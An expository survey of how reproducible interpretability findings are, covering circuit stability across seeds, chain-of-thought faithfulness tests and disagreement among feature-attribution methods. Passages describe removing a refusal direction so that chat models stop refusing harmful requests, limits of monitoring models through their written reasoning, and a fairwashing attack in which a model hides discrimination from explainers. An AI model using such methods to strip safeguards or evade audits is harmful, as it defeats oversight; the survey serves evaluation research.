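All ten runs had an accuracy between 91% and 99%. He and colleagues tested every head and, where no single head was enough, every pair of heads, so the variation comes from the systems themselves. The 90% threshold can exaggerate small differences, because a set of heads that succeeds on 89% of pairs fails the test, but it cannot explain why the best single head succeeded on 99.4% of pairs in one run and only 23.6% in another. The mechanism also changed during training. In one run, the best head's success rate fell from 93% to 29% while accuracy stayed above 94%.

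Careless measurement can add apparent differences. When He and colleagues estimated success rates from only 100 prompts, they accepted 38% of claims that were false by half a percentage point.

Some parts of a model are more reproducible than others. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, trained 26 small architectures up to 50 times each and matched every attention head with the most similar one in the same layer of another run. In an eight-layer model, average similarity was about 1.0 in the first layer but 0.70 in the fifth. Weight decay, which keeps weights small during training, made heads in the deeper models more reproducible and hardly affected performance. Two developers could therefore build equally good models whose circuits differ in how consistently they reappear after retraining.

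### The case that features recur

The strongest evidence that mechanisms recur across models comes from experiments that change a model's behaviour. He and colleagues studied five chat models from several developers and found in each a single direction in the activations on which refusal of harmful requests depends. Removing it cut the refusal rate for these requests from 65–91% to at most 1.4%. The type of mechanism therefore recurs, but the researchers had to locate it separately in each model.

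Studies of circuits show a similar pattern. *What, Where, and How* (2026) found that two models for computer code had dedicated circuits for the same concepts, but in different layers. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) found that attention heads that attend to the previous token emerged at roughly the same stage of training in every seed of a small Pythia model. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) reports that circuits differ between architectures with about a billion parameters, but its extension of this result to much larger commercial models is conjecture.

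Some of the instability may affect only connections outside a circuit's core. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) searched for circuits under five input conditions in each of five models. The connections common to all five conditions formed a core that gave the correct token 72–107% of the probability it had with the full circuit. In the smallest model, 82% of core connections appeared in all three repeat searches, compared with 1% of connections specific to one condition.

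Autoencoders can also work across models. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) translated the activations of four model families into a common space and trained one autoencoder on them. The autoencoder left 13–15% of the variance unexplained in those four models, and 11% in OLMo, a model it had not been trained on. This suggests that the models have much structure in common. It is weaker evidence that they use the same individual features, since Ghosh and colleagues showed that reconstruction can be good even when features match poorly. The examples of common features in *One Adapter Pair per Model* also came from a group selected for high agreement.

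*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that untrained language models had more similar representations than trained ones (scores of 0.864 and 0.612), so some of the similarity between models comes from their architecture. Findings also depend on how similarity is measured. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) corrected for differences in model size and found that vision and language models agree on which items are close neighbours, but that their overall similarity does not grow with size. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) replied that models also agree on larger-scale relationships between items, and that only exact distances converge weakly.

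Tools for comparing two models can also be biased towards finding shared features. A crosscoder is an autoencoder trained on two models at once, and *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) notes that its training objective favours features that help reconstruct both. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) found that a crosscoder classified many features as shared even though their directions in the two models were almost unrelated. The classification may still be correct, because separately trained models can represent the same concept along different directions.

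Overall, the evidence suggests that concepts and some types of mechanism recur across models. It gives little reason to expect a particular attention head or autoencoder feature to have an exact counterpart in another model.

### Stated reasoning

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Reading these steps requires no special tools, but the answer may not depend on them. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes several ways to test whether it does. Researchers can ask for the answer without the steps, insert a mistake into one of them, or replace them with meaningless filler. If the answer stays the same, the model probably did not need the written steps.

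*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested 16 models for necessity, or how often the answer changes when a reasoning step is removed. General-purpose models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, scored below 18%. Two DeepSeek-R1 models, which developers had trained to reason by rewarding good results, scored 91–93% on mathematics problems but only 36–40% when judging whether a text was positive or negative. Not every model labelled as "reasoning" scored high. On the positive-or-negative task, Grok-4 scored 1.4% in its reasoning mode, less than in its ordinary mode.

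The test was the same for every model, so the variation comes from how much each model's answers depend on the steps it writes. Reading those steps as an explanation is therefore a more faithful method for some models than for others. The R1 scores show that the method's faithfulness can also vary by task.

A low score does not prove that the steps are false. If a film review praises the acting, the plot and the music, a model may use all three, and removing any one would not change its answer. A capable model may also work out a missing step of a calculation internally. Such redundancy could explain part of the gap between R1's two tasks, and perhaps some of the gap between models.

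A high score does not prove that the reasoning is complete. *Lie to Me* (2026), reviewing earlier work, notes that models can appear faithful while leaving out key factors, and that some model families are much easier to monitor through their reasoning than others. One comparison it describes found three reasoning models much more faithful than their ordinary counterparts, but it tested them only with questions that hint at the answer the user prefers.

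### What a team can claim about validated use

A claim about a particular head or feature applies only to the model version that researchers tested, because retraining can move the mechanism to other heads or features without changing accuracy. Within that version, the claim may not hold for every way of asking the same question. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared 136 pairs of task variants and found that a circuit for one variant often failed to explain the model's behaviour on the other. A team that relies on a circuit should therefore limit its claims to the kinds of prompt it tested the circuit on.

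Autoencoders cannot support a claim that something is absent from a model. Suppose a team searches a model's autoencoder features for signs of deception, finds none and approves the model for giving financial advice. An autoencoder trained with another seed might have produced such a feature. The team can use the features it finds as leads for further tests, but they are not a complete list of the model's features.

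Interventions can support firmer claims if researchers define the prompts in advance. He and colleagues registered their claims about seven chat models, and the number of tests they expected to run, before testing. They confirmed 220 of the 223 claims they tested, using a procedure that limits the chance of accepting a false claim to 5%. Their refusal result also suggests that refusal rates measured on an intact model do not apply to a copy from which someone has removed the refusal direction. A developer that releases a model's weights therefore cannot extend its safety results to modified copies.

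Some teams may want to use a model only if people review its written reasoning. They would need tests showing that this model's answers depend on its reasoning in the task they use it for. R1's results on mathematics, for example, would not justify relying on such a review when R1 judges the tone of customer complaints. The teams would also have to repeat the tests whenever they replaced the model.

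## Separating differences between systems from differences between explanation methods

Suppose a security team explains one program for detecting network attacks with SHAP and another with LIME, and the explanations rank different features highest. The programs may work differently, or the two methods may rank features differently even for the same program. The team may also have chosen poor settings for one method, or a method that uses random sampling may have produced an unusual result by chance.

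*Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports that LIME and SHAP ranked the features of a single neural network so differently that the average rank correlation was −0.14. In another of its comparisons, on different traffic data, the correlation between the rankings for a neural network and a tree ensemble was −0.24, but the two models were explained with different versions of LIME. The second figure is weak evidence that the models differ, because a change of method alone can make the correlation negative.

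### Measuring agreement

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists about explanation methods that contradict each other on the same prediction, which researchers now call the disagreement problem. Of the 25, 21 had often run into it. All but one said that the numbers from different methods are not directly comparable, since LIME returns the coefficients of a linear model and SHAP returns shares of a prediction. These data scientists instead compared the top features, their order and their signs.

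Krishna and colleagues turned these habits into measures, including top-*k* overlap and rank correlation. Another, sign agreement, is the share of the top *k* features that both explanations include with the same sign. The three measures can give opposite verdicts. Here are three invented explanations of one refused loan, where a positive number means that the feature raised the predicted risk:

| Feature | Method 1 | Method 2 | Method 3 |
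|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0.5 |
| Debt | 0.4 | −0.5 | 0.3 |
| Late payments | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Savings | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Age | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Ranking the features by size and ignoring signs, except for sign agreement, gives:

| Agreement with method 1 | Method 2 | Method 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Top-2 overlap | 100% | 50% |
| Sign agreement, top 2 | 0% | 50% |
| Rank correlation | 0.5 | 0.9 |

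Method 2 is closer to method 1 by top-2 overlap, but method 3 is closer by the other two measures. An applicant would probably consider method 2 the worse match, because it counts income and debt in the applicant's favour.

Explanations can also agree by luck. If two methods ranked *d* features at random, their top *k* would overlap by *k*/*d* on average. Krishna and colleagues compared the top five of seven features in records of criminal defendants, where random rankings would overlap by 71% and no two lists can overlap by less than 60%. A common correction is

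$$\frac{\text{observed} - \text{chance}}{1 - \text{chance}}$$

which turns an overlap of 80% into 0.30. A stricter measure, which requires the same feature in the same position, has a chance level of 1/*d*. That is 14% for the defendants and 5% for a credit dataset with 20 features, so some of the lower agreement that the study found on the credit data is a matter of arithmetic.

The rank correlation between two random rankings of *d* features averages zero for any *d*. But its standard deviation is 1/√(*d* − 1), or 0.41 with seven features, so a single correlation of 0.4 could easily arise by chance.

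### Several methods on one system

Krishna and colleagues applied six explanation methods to models for tables, text and images. When the methods ranked the 11 most important words for a model that sorts news by topic, most pairs agreed on fewer than 10% of the positions. On photographs, LIME and SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when both scored image segments. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, had a correlation of 0.001 on individual pixels.

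Such disagreement does not always mean that a method is wrong. In the defendant data, plain gradients consistently disagreed with Integrated Gradients. Program A from the eye-screening example shows how this can happen. Its slopes are 0.75 for bleeding and 0.25 for deposit, so plain gradients rank bleeding first. For a photograph with bleeding of 0.1 and deposit of 0.9, Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives bleeding 0.075 and deposit 0.225, so it ranks deposit first. The gradient describes the effect of a small change, while Integrated Gradients divides the score between the two features. Sarpong and Commey trace many disagreements to choices like these and argue that asking which explanation is correct is usually the wrong question.

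Practitioners have no settled way to choose between explanation methods that disagree. Of 14 people in a follow-up survey who had met this problem at work, seven used personal rules of thumb and five could not describe any way to resolve it. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead trained models so that explanation methods would agree about them. Training this way produces a different system, so the agreement cannot show which method was right about the original one.

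Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning*, asked whether the same explanation methods disagree with each other for every system. They trained 100 small networks on each of three tabular datasets and 20 on news texts, varying only the starting weights. For each network, they ranked the ten pairs of five explanation methods from most to least similar. The average correlation between two networks' rankings ranged from 0.57 to 0.95, depending on the dataset and the measure of similarity.

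These averages are probably too high because they leave out correlations that were not statistically significant. With only ten pairs to rank, a correlation has to be beyond about ±0.5 to be significant. How much two methods disagree depends partly on the system, even when the systems differ only in their starting weights.

### Settings and repeat runs

KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values by fitting a linear model to the scores for sampled combinations of features, and the user chooses how many combinations to sample. On a breast cancer dataset with 30 features, Müller and colleagues explained each case ten times and measured the distance between the results. The average distance was about 83,000 with 25 combinations (the default in the software they used), 0.45 with 50 and 0.21 with 125. The first figure is probably so large because 25 scores cannot determine 30 values.

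They also report that some models needed up to twelve times as many samples or steps as others before their explanations settled. The exact factor is doubtful because the paper's averages do not clearly fit its rule for when an explanation has settled. But if the number needed varies at all, a number that is enough for system A may be too low for system B, and the extra noise in B's explanations could look like a difference between the systems.

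Some noise remains even with sensible settings. *Shaping Up SHAP* (2023) explained one case 20 times with 200 combinations. The sets of features that received any credit had an average overlap of 0.74, measured as the number of features in both sets divided by the number in either.

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied repeat runs on a larger scale in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*. They kept each trained model fixed and ran KernelSHAP five times, each time with a new random sample of 100 background cases to supply the values of absent features. The table shows how often the top-ranked feature changed for a transformer.

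| Dataset | Cases where the top feature changed at least once | Pairs of runs with different top features |
|---|---|---|
| German credit applicants | 8.1% | 4.4% |
| Diabetes patients | 11.4% | 5.9% |
| Give Me Some Credit (loan delinquency) | 67.7% | 42.9% |

The delinquency data have ten features, few enough for KernelSHAP to try every combination, so the variation probably comes from the background samples. Increasing the number of background cases from 100 to 1,600 takes more computation, but it reduced the share of run pairs with different top-three features from 49% to 19%.

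The distance between the two lists of attributions showed much less disagreement. In almost all comparisons, it stayed within the threshold that Hwang, Lee and colleagues had set using simulated random attributions. This contrast partly reflects their thresholds, since the one for the top three features was so low that replacing a single feature exceeded it. But small changes in attributions can also reorder features whose attributions are nearly equal.

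Explanations that are consistent across runs can still differ from the explanation produced by using all the training data as background. Replacing the random background with 100 representative points made the runs much more alike. But for a decision tree on the delinquency data, 89% of these explanations had a different top three features from the full-data explanation, compared with 6% for random samples.

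Two systems can use the same background cases and random draws, as in the study of credit applicants by Brunet and colleagues. This keeps sampling differences out of the comparison, but the result may hold only for those draws, so repeating the whole comparison with several backgrounds is safer.

### Crossing systems with methods

To separate these sources, a team can explain every system with every method and repeat each combination several times. If *y* is the importance of one feature for system *i*, method *j* and run *r*, then

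$$y_{ijr} = \mu + s_i + m_j + c_{ij} + e_{ijr}$$

Here μ is the overall average, *s* is the effect of the system, *m* is the effect of the method and *e* is the variation between runs. The term *c* is the interaction, the part of the result that belongs to a particular combination of system and method. Take these invented averages:

| | Method 1 | Method 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.50 |
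| System B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| Average | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The overall average is 0.45. A averages 0.50 and B averages 0.40, so the system effect is +0.05 for A and −0.05 for B. The method effect is zero. Without an interaction, A would score 0.50 with both methods, but it scores 0.10 more with method 1 and 0.10 less with method 2. For B the signs are reversed. The interaction is therefore ±0.10 and accounts for 80% of the variation in the table. The feature is more important for A according to method 1, but more important for B according to method 2.

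A team that explained A only with method 1 and B only with method 2 would find a difference of 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. The result would look sound because it happens to equal the difference between the two systems' averages, and the team would never learn that the methods differ on which system relies more on the feature.

The size of these effects depends on each method's scale, which is a problem if the methods' numbers are not comparable. The reversal is more robust because it remains after any rescaling that keeps a method's numbers in the same order, as long as the team rescales both systems' numbers in the same way.

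Repeating runs lets the team judge whether an interaction could be due to chance. If single runs vary with a standard deviation of σ and the team makes *n* runs per combination, the estimated interaction has a standard error of σ/(2√*n*). With σ = 0.2 and one run per combination, the standard error is 0.10, as large as the interaction itself. With 25 runs per combination, it is 0.02.

*Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a study of language models' answers rather than of attributions, used one run per combination and left out the interaction term, so its "residual" combines any interaction with unexplained variation. The same analysis of the table above would attribute 20% of the variation to the systems and leave the other 80% unexplained. The study's models gave the same output every time, so repeating the runs would not have helped, but including the interaction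 term would have.

Rerunning the explanation method is enough to support a claim about one deployed model, but a claim about an architecture also requires several retrained copies. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) applied several methods to ten fine-tuned copies of a language model to test whether attributions favour certain words or positions. Averaging one method's results over the copies does not separate the models' bias from the method's. But the methods gave different results on the same copy, so at least some of them must add their own bias.

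Studies that vary one source of difference at a time cannot measure how the sources interact. Apicella and colleagues varied sources of training randomness separately, and Hwang, Lee and colleagues did the same with retraining and background sampling. In the study by Hwang, Lee and colleagues, retraining usually changed explanations more than resampling the background did on the two small datasets. Resampling changed them more on the two large ones, so neither source is safe to ignore in general.

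The same approach works with more than two factors. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) divided the variance in automatic scores for descriptions of language-model features among five sources. For Pythia-160M, random draws accounted for 50% of the variance in one score and 20% in another, while the choice of text corpus accounted for 38% and 60%. These shares depend on the particular measurement and are not fixed properties of a model or method.

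### A reversal in chest X-ray networks

In *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, Elangovan and Ting (2026) found that two explanation methods ranked the same networks differently by stability. They trained three networks to classify chest X-rays. Before and after fine-tuning, they used two gradient-based methods, LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++, to make heat maps of the important regions in 2,430 images that all three networks classified correctly at both stages. A network's explanations counted as stable if its heat maps changed little between the stages. The table shows two of the study's stability measures, the overlap of the highlighted areas and the correlation between the full maps.

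| Network | Overlap, LayerCAM | Overlap, Grad-CAM++ | Correlation, LayerCAM | Correlation, Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 | 0.368 | 0.345 |
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 | 0.220 | 0.386 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 | 0.403 | 0.506 |

When stability is measured by overlap, InceptionV3 is more stable than DenseNet201 under LayerCAM but less stable under Grad-CAM++. For these two networks, the interaction between system and explanation method is ±0.031, while the system effect is only ±0.008. Elangovan and Ting conclude that a claim about stability must name the explanation method.

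The table suggests that it must also name the measure. When stability is measured by correlation, the reversal between InceptionV3 and DenseNet201 is in the opposite direction, and ResNet50V2, the least stable network by overlap, is the most stable under both methods. Chance may contribute to this, because a network with larger highlighted areas can appear more stable by overlap. Two randomly placed areas that each cover 80% of an image have an expected overlap of about 0.67, compared with 0.33 for areas that each cover half.

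In other cases, changing the explanation method alters the size of a difference between systems but not its direction. For example, Thackshanaramana found a gap between tree and linear models that was smaller under LIME than under SHAP.

### Control models

A crossed design shows how large the differences are, but a team also needs cases where it knows what to expect.

The simplest control is to run the same method twice on the same model and input, which shows how much explanations differ because of noise alone. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) grouped the values of a continuous feature into bins and measured how much the explanations changed. With five or more bins, LIME's explanations changed no more than they did between two ordinary runs. SHAP's changed 3 to 14 times as much as LIME's and varied less between runs. Without the control, LIME's noise could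 have looked like an effect of the bins.

Another control replaces a trained model's weights with random ones, which should substantially change the explanations. Sarpong and Commey report that guided backpropagation and deconvolution failed this test in experiments by Adebayo and colleagues. A team that used such a method on two systems might get similar explanations even if the systems worked very differently. A reliable method must pass this test, but passing doesn't prove a method reliable, because one that used the weights only to generate random attributions would also pass.

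Models that rely on known features provide a stronger test. In a procedure that Sarpong and Commey attribute to Bastings and colleagues, researchers add a word that signals the class to the training texts of one class, confirm that the trained model uses it, and check whether the explanation method ranks that word near the top. The "John" and "James" experiment by Loncour and colleagues used a similar idea.

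Before using an explanation method to compare systems, a team needs to test it on two kinds of model pairs whose differences are already known. One pair should compute the same function in different ways, like the two networks that both output *x*₁. Some rules for layer-wise relevance propagation give these networks different attributions, which is a false alarm if the team wants to know how outputs depend on inputs. The other pair should rely on different features, like eye-screening programs A and B. Conditional SHAP gives both programs the same attributions, so it doesn't reveal the difference. A method that passes both tests is a better candidate for the real comparison, although real systems may use features in subtler ways than the test models do.

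### When nobody knows the right answer

For most deployed systems, nobody knows how much each feature matters, so the crossed design can show that methods 1 and 2 give conflicting results about systems A and B, but not which method is right. Both may be right if one measures the effect of changing a feature alone and the other also counts information that the feature shares with other features.

Averaging over methods does not solve this, because the average depends on which methods the team includes. In the worked example, A's average importance is 0.10 higher than B's. Adding another method that gives the same results as method 1 would raise the gap to 0.17, while one that matches method 2 would lower it to 0.03. With four methods like method 2 and one like method 1, B's average is higher.

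Agreement among most methods is weak evidence for the same reason. In the intrusion study, modified versions of Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT had rank correlations above 0.9, but both explained the same neural network and used the same rule for choosing a reference input. *Protocol-Aware Auditing* therefore treats their agreement as a sign of consistent settings, not an independent check that either is correct.

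A team can sometimes avoid the dispute by asking a narrower question, such as how often each system's decision changes when one feature takes values from other cases. The team can make those substitutions and count the changes. The count measures each system's behavior and does not depend on an attribution method. However, the team still has to choose the replacement values, and if these create inputs unlike real data, the count may not reflect how the systems behave in use.

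## Why a ranking of explanation methods may not carry over to another system

Suppose a hospital tries several explanation methods on eye-screening program A and gives each one a faithfulness score. One method, M, scores highest. The hospital later replaces A with program B and keeps using M. Its reasoning has three premises:

1. M scored best on A.
2. The score measures faithfulness.
3. B performs the same task as A.

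The hospital concludes that M is the most faithful method for B. This doesn't follow even if all three premises are true, because faithfulness is how well an explanation matches one particular system. The argument also needs the assumption that the same explanation methods suit systems built for the same task.

### A ranking that reverses

That assumption can fail even for two systems with equal scores on all the data, such as model C, which averages *x*₁ and *x*₂, and its variant, which uses the larger of the two.

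We compare how occlusion and a simple version of LIME explain the input (2, 2). Both remove a feature by setting it to zero. This version of LIME fits a linear model to the scores for all four combinations of kept and removed features, with a penalty that shrinks the model's coefficients by 10%.

Infidelity is a common faithfulness score. In one form, it measures how badly the attributions predict the drop in score when random sets of features are missing. If *S* is such a set and φᵢ is the attribution of feature *i*, then

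$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_S\left[\left(\sum_{i \in S}\phi_i - \big(f(x) - f(x_{\setminus S})\big)\right)^2\right]$$

where the last term is the score without the features in *S*. Lower is better. Let *S* be *x*₁, *x*₂ or both, with equal probability. Removing them lowers C's score by 1, 1 and 2, and the variant's by 0, 0 and 2.

| | Model C (average) | Variant (larger feature) |
|---|---|---|
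| Occlusion's attributions | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| LIME's attributions | (0.9, 0.9) | (0.9, 0.9) |
| Infidelity of occlusion | 0 | 1.33 |
| Infidelity of LIME | 0.02 | 0.55 |

Occlusion is better for C, and LIME is better for the variant. C adds up contributions from the two features, so removing them one at a time shows what each contributes. In the variant, either feature can replace the other, so removing one has no effect. The ranking depends on how a system combines its features, and neither the task nor the data determines that here.

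### Scores that alter the input

Deletion and insertion tests also work by removing features. A deletion test removes them in order of attributed importance and records how quickly the score falls. An insertion test starts with a blank input and adds the features back in the same order. For a photograph with bleeding and deposit both at 0.9, removing bleeding lowers program A's score to 0.225, while removing deposit lowers it only to 0.675. A deletion test therefore gives better results to explanations that rank bleeding first, which is the correct ranking for A.

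A photograph with heavy deposit and no bleeding is unlike the training data, so a network's score may drop because the image is unusual rather than because the missing part was important.

In *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025) identify a bias in scores that measure how well attributions predict a system's outputs on altered inputs. The best possible method for such a score is the one that fits its attributions to those same inputs. With random noise and squared error, that method is a form of LIME, which becomes the gradient as the noise shrinks towards zero. If the test instead replaces features with their averages and weights the combinations suitably, the best method is SHAP. A high score may therefore mean only that a method alters inputs in the same way as the test. This bias would also favour the same methods on every system, so a ranking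 could carry over without reflecting faithfulness.

Rawal and colleagues compared explanation methods on four datasets and included one that returned random attributions. It did particularly well on two widely used scores, PGI and PGU. PGI measures how much the model's output changes when the tester adds noise to the features rated important in the explanation, and PGU measures the change when the tester adds noise to the unimportant ones.

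Different faithfulness scores can also put different methods first. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) introduced LATEC, a benchmark of 17 explanation methods and 20 scores, 11 of them for faithfulness. On images, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) for transformers came first on three faithfulness scores and last on another. Occlusion ranked anywhere from 2nd to 16th. Whether "M scored best on A" is true may therefore depend on which faithfulness score was used.

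### Agreement with regions that people marked

Another approach compares heat maps with regions that experts have marked, such as a radiologist's outline of a diseased area. *Towards a Unified Evaluation of Explanation Methods without Ground Truth* (2019) points out that this assumes a network cannot learn to use irrelevant objects. But a network can learn to detect a collapsed lung by the chest tube that doctors often use to treat it. A faithful heat map would then highlight the tube and score badly.

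*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) compared seven methods on networks that detect ten findings. Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse heat map from a network's last convolutional layer, generally did best, but it overlapped with radiologists' outlines 26.6% less on average than a separate group of radiologists did. The network was very good at detecting support devices such as tubes and pacemakers, but the brightest point of the heat map fell on the device only 35.7% of the time.

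A heat map that misses the disease is hard to interpret, because the network may rely on something else, the explanation method may be unfaithful, or both. A team that blames the wrong one may reject a good network or a faithful explanation.

Good overlap can be misleading too. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020) tested eight methods on networks that detect pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) or pneumonia. It compared them with a single map made by averaging all the marked regions in the training and validation data. This map was the same for every X-ray and used no information from the network. Only XRAI matched the marked regions significantly better than the average map.

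| Map | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Average of marked regions | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| XRAI | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

The figures are areas under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is a perfect match. For pneumonia, two of the methods matched the marked regions better when the network had random weights than when it was trained, so what helped their maps find pneumonia was not what the network had learned.

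The agreement between explanations and expert judgment can also change with the data. *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions* examined networks that detect glaucoma, an eye disease. On photographs from the researchers' own dataset, most heat maps of diseased eyes highlighted the parts of the optic disc that doctors consider important. On photographs from other sources, this agreement disappeared, and the networks were less accurate.

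### Agreement with a supposed true explanation

*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) distinguishes two meanings of "ground truth": the features that determine the correct answer in the data, and the features that influence the model's prediction. Only the second can be used to test whether an explanation is faithful to the model. Researchers can sometimes identify these features for synthetic data or very simple models.

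Benchmarks for linear models often treat the coefficients as the true explanation for every input. Such a benchmark would count a correct attribution as an error if it ranked the features differently, as Integrated Gradients does for program A when deposit far exceeds bleeding.

Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, argue that comparison with one ideal explanation hides differences between equally accurate models. Common measures compare only the order of the features and the signs of their attributions. For a linear model with coefficients of 0.7 and 0.3, any explanation with two positive attributions and the first feature ranked higher therefore gets a perfect score. The same explanation also gets a perfect score for a model with coefficients of 0.5 and 0.3, although the first feature matters relatively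 less there. The 2025 paper gives a more extreme pair of models, one with coefficients of 0.99 and 0.01 and the other with 0.99 and 0.98. A method could return the same explanation for all four models and get a perfect score on each.

This example mainly shows the weakness of comparing ranks. Each model has its own coefficients, so a measure that compared their sizes would tell the models apart. The argument is stronger when the reference is a set of regions marked by people, because that reference is the same for every network. If two networks detect the same disease from different parts of an X-ray, a faithful method has to produce different maps, and at least one of them will score lower because it doesn't fully match the marked regions.

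### AXE

Rawal and colleagues propose three principles for scoring explanations:

- **Local contextualization:** the best explanation may change from one input to another.
- **Model relativism:** the best explanation may change from one model to another.
- **On-manifold evaluation:** an explanation's score should not depend on how the model treats off-data inputs.

By their analysis, comparing ranks or signs with a fixed reference violates the first two principles, and PGI and PGU violate the third. Their own score, AXE, needs neither a true explanation nor altered inputs. It measures how well the features that an explanation calls important predict the model's outputs on real cases:

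1. For one input, take the *n* features with the largest attributions, ignoring signs.
2. Using only those features, find the *k* cases in the dataset that are closest to the input.
3. Predict the model's output for the input from its outputs for those cases.
4. Repeat this for every input, choosing the features afresh each time. AXE is the share of correct predictions.

To avoid choosing *n*, a user can calculate AXE for every possible *n* and take the area under the resulting curve.

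In an example with two features, the data form four clusters centred on (2, 2), (−2, 2), (−2, −2) and (2, −2), and the model outputs 1 when *x*₁ is positive. For the input (2, 2), if an explanation names *x*₁, the nearest neighbours on that feature all have an output of 1, so the prediction is correct. If it names *x*₂, the nearest neighbours come from both upper clusters, and only about half have an output of 1. PGI cannot distinguish these explanations until the noise is wide enough to push the input across the boundary at *x*₁ = 0, and noise that wide puts many of the altered inputs outside the clusters.

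Rawal and colleagues also scored four explanations of one diabetes prediction, with *n* = 4 and *k* = 5. SHAP scored 1.0, Integrated Gradients 0.8, LIME 0.6 and gradients 0.4. With five neighbours, the score can move only in steps of 0.2, so each method differs from the next by a single neighbour. Such a small difference on one prediction is little evidence of which method is best for other patients, let alone for other systems.

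Their main experiment tested whether AXE can detect fairwashing, in which a developer makes a discriminatory model look harmless. They used an attack that Slack and colleagues published in 2019. The attacked model decides real cases by race or gender, but switches to a harmless feature when an input looks like one of the altered copies that LIME or SHAP creates. The researchers built ten such models from one lending dataset and two criminal justice datasets. They then checked whether each score preferred the correct explanation, which names race or gender, to one that names a decoy (the harmless feature). Their results also allow a stricter check, in which the correct explanation must beat those that name any other feature as well:

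| Score | Correct explanation beats decoys | Correct explanation beats all others |
|---|---|---|
| AXE | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| PGI | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| PGU | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

PGI and PGU do badly because they also query off-data inputs, where the attacked models behave differently. The 2026 paper presents these same results as a test on equally accurate models, because the original model and its disguised versions make nearly the same predictions on real cases.

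The experiment suits AXE, however, because each model used a single feature for real cases and no other feature predicted its outputs nearly as well. The incorrect explanations scored 0.53 to 0.79 on average, compared with at least 0.95 for the correct ones. If a lender's model used race but an applicant's neighbourhood predicted its outputs equally well, AXE would score an explanation that named the neighbourhood as highly as one that named race.

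AXE uses only a model's outputs for the cases in the dataset. If two models give the same outputs for all these cases, any explanation gets the same AXE score for both, even if one model uses only *x*₁ and the other only *x*₂. AXE therefore satisfies model relativism only for models whose outputs differ on at least one case in the dataset. Conditional Shapley values have the same limitation.

Rawal and colleagues think models that differ only on inputs outside the data should have the same explanation. That is reasonable for an auditor checking how a lender treated its past applicants, but less helpful to a team that expects new kinds of input, because the differences it needs to find may lie outside the data. AXE also ignores signs, so it cannot detect an explanation that shows debt as helping an applicant when it actually counted against them.

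### What happens when researchers change the system

The best evidence that rankings carry over comes from LATEC. Klein and colleagues tested explanation methods on ordinary images, 3D medical scans and point clouds (sets of points that describe a 3D shape), with three architectures for each type of data. Rankings changed little between architectures or datasets as long as the type of data stayed the same.

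They name two exceptions, LRP and the three methods in the Grad-CAM family, which together make up four of the 14 methods that can run on both convolutional networks and transformers. The Grad-CAM methods use a late layer of the network, which may represent different things in different architectures. LRP needs different rules for transformers, so it is not quite the same method on both. The other three methods in the benchmark use a transformer's attention and do not work on convolutional networks. If one of them is best for program A, it may not be available for program B.

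Changing the type of data had a much larger effect. LIME had the best average faithfulness rank on point clouds, at 5.2 out of 14 methods, but averaged 14.7 out of 17 on images. Klein and colleagues recommend Expected Gradients, a method related to both Integrated Gradients and SHAP, as consistently among the best for faithfulness and robustness. But its average faithfulness rank on point clouds was 8.0 out of 14, about the middle.

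These rankings summarise many inputs, so a method can keep its position even if it does well on different inputs for each system. The stability also doesn't prove that the scores measure faithfulness, since a bias towards certain methods would carry over too. Klein and colleagues chose the methods' settings for each dataset, whereas Müller and colleagues recommend tuning them for each model. In a check on the five top-ranked methods, though, other reasonable settings did not change the results much.

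When Arun and colleagues switched from pneumothorax to pneumonia in chest X-rays, keeping the same architecture, XRAI remained the best method for locating disease and a smoothed version of Integrated Gradients remained the worst. But three of the eight methods went from failing to passing the test with random weights.

In Elangovan and Ting's results, the ranking of LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++ also depended on the network. LayerCAM was more stable than Grad-CAM++ for DenseNet201 but less stable for the other two networks when stability was measured by the correlation between maps. The ranking did not reverse when stability was measured by overlap.

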